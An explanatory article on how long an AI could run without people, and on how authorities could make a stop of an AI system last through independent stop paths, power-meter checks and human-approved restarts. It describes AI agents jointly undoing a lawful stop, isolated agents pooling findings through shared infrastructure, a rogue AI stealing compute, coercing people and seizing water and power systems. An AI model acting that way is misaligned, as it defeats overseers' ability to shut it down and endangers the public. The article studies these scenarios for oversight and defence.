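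The power supply would probably fail before the chips, which last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, a research group. Fortune interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), and several described broken cranks in the small gas engines that supply some data centres. AI computing makes demand swing faster than most such equipment can handle.

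The stock model used earlier for chips gives a rough idea of how much faster a site could lose its engines than its chips. Suppose a data centre has 100 gas engines and needs 80, and that 1 percent of the working engines break down each day with nobody to repair them. Fewer than 80 would be working after about 22 days. At the 9 percent annual failure rate Meta measured for its AI hardware, the site would take about two and a half years to lose a fifth of its chips. The engine failure rate is invented, and an AI could keep running for longer by switching off most of its chips and holding healthy engines in reserve. A site on the grid would depend on how long distant power stations kept working without staff.

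It would be much harder for an AI population to grow without people than to stay switched on. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations and buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build more data centres.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

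Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks software holds back today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, and AI is improving quickly. Lee doubts their hands are good enough, and expects repairs to be a bigger obstacle than manufacturing. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker who lasts for decades. He cites a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't done so.

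Lee also argues that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error.

The balance of power could change before robots replaced everybody. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human workers, and that robots will take over the physical work later. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. She warns that if it needed only a few thousand, a small group it had coerced or won over could keep it running.

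AI systems depend on people today, but that doesn't give people a convenient way to shut one down. The workers who maintain the power grid can't withhold their work from one AI system without also withholding it from hospitals and homes, so the AI wouldn't need to persuade them to keep working. As AI Impacts argues, an AI's dependence on people is a good reason for it not to destroy human society, but this only protects people from an AI that cares about its own future. The dependence is much less useful for stopping an AI that steals computing power and otherwise leaves the economy alone.

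Governments could try to keep AI partly dependent on people, for example by requiring human crews at power stations that supply data centres. Cotra notes that AI capable of looking after itself might still struggle if people had never let it run the physical equipment. But she expects companies throughout the AI industry to automate as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper.

### When AI agents run the infrastructure

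Companies can hand control of the support chain to AI long before robots are ready to do its physical work. AI agents increasingly schedule work in data centres, defend networks, manage logins and keep services available. An order to stop an AI system may therefore have to pass through other AI agents.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analysed a small model of such infrastructure by hand and found that agents that seemed safe when reviewed individually could together undo a lawful stop. They ran no experiment, so the result doesn't show whether or how often real agents would do this. But it means an inspector can't approve a data centre by checking each agent's permissions separately.

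Sahoo and Shenk also cite a real incident in 2026 in which agents meant to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure and pooled what they had discovered. The agents didn't take over a data centre. The rogue AI in RAND's exercise went further and controlled water and power systems. A power company whose systems were controlled by an AI couldn't rely on its usual control software and might have to send someone to open a switch by hand.

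### Making a stop last

Sahoo and Shenk recommend that authorities decide in advance how quickly a stop must take effect, how long it must last and which failures it must survive. A regulator might require a data centre to stop a dangerous system within ten minutes and keep it off for 30 days, even if the main network and login system were both down.

Stopping a running AI system from outside requires a way to send the stop order that is independent of the system. A second control panel isn't independent if it uses the same login system as the agents, or if an agent can change its settings. The network, power, staff and supplier behind the panel must be independent in the same way. Different failures may require different paths, such as a separate network if the login system fails and a hand-operated switch if all the networks fail. Staff need to practise so that they know which one to use.

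The authority also needs independent evidence that the stop worked. An operator's records cover only the copies it knows about. An inspector could compare them with readings from a power meter that the agents can't alter. If 1,000 chips recorded as idle were still drawing full power, something would be running on them. A meter would be less likely to reveal a copy on one busy server among thousands, so the inspector would also need to examine a sample of machines.

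People must control restarts. Cloud companies use software that restarts failed services automatically, because customers pay for reliability. After a safety stop, that software should keep the system off until it can confirm that an authorised person has approved a restart. Sahoo and Shenk suggest writing this into contracts, so that a company doesn't miss its reliability targets by obeying a stop.

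The rule can also keep unrelated systems off. If the approval system fails for two hours, a hospital's booking service that crashes during that time may have to stay off, because the software can't distinguish it from the system people wanted to stop. Exempting hospitals would avoid this, but somebody would have to make sure that no AI agent could grant the exemption.
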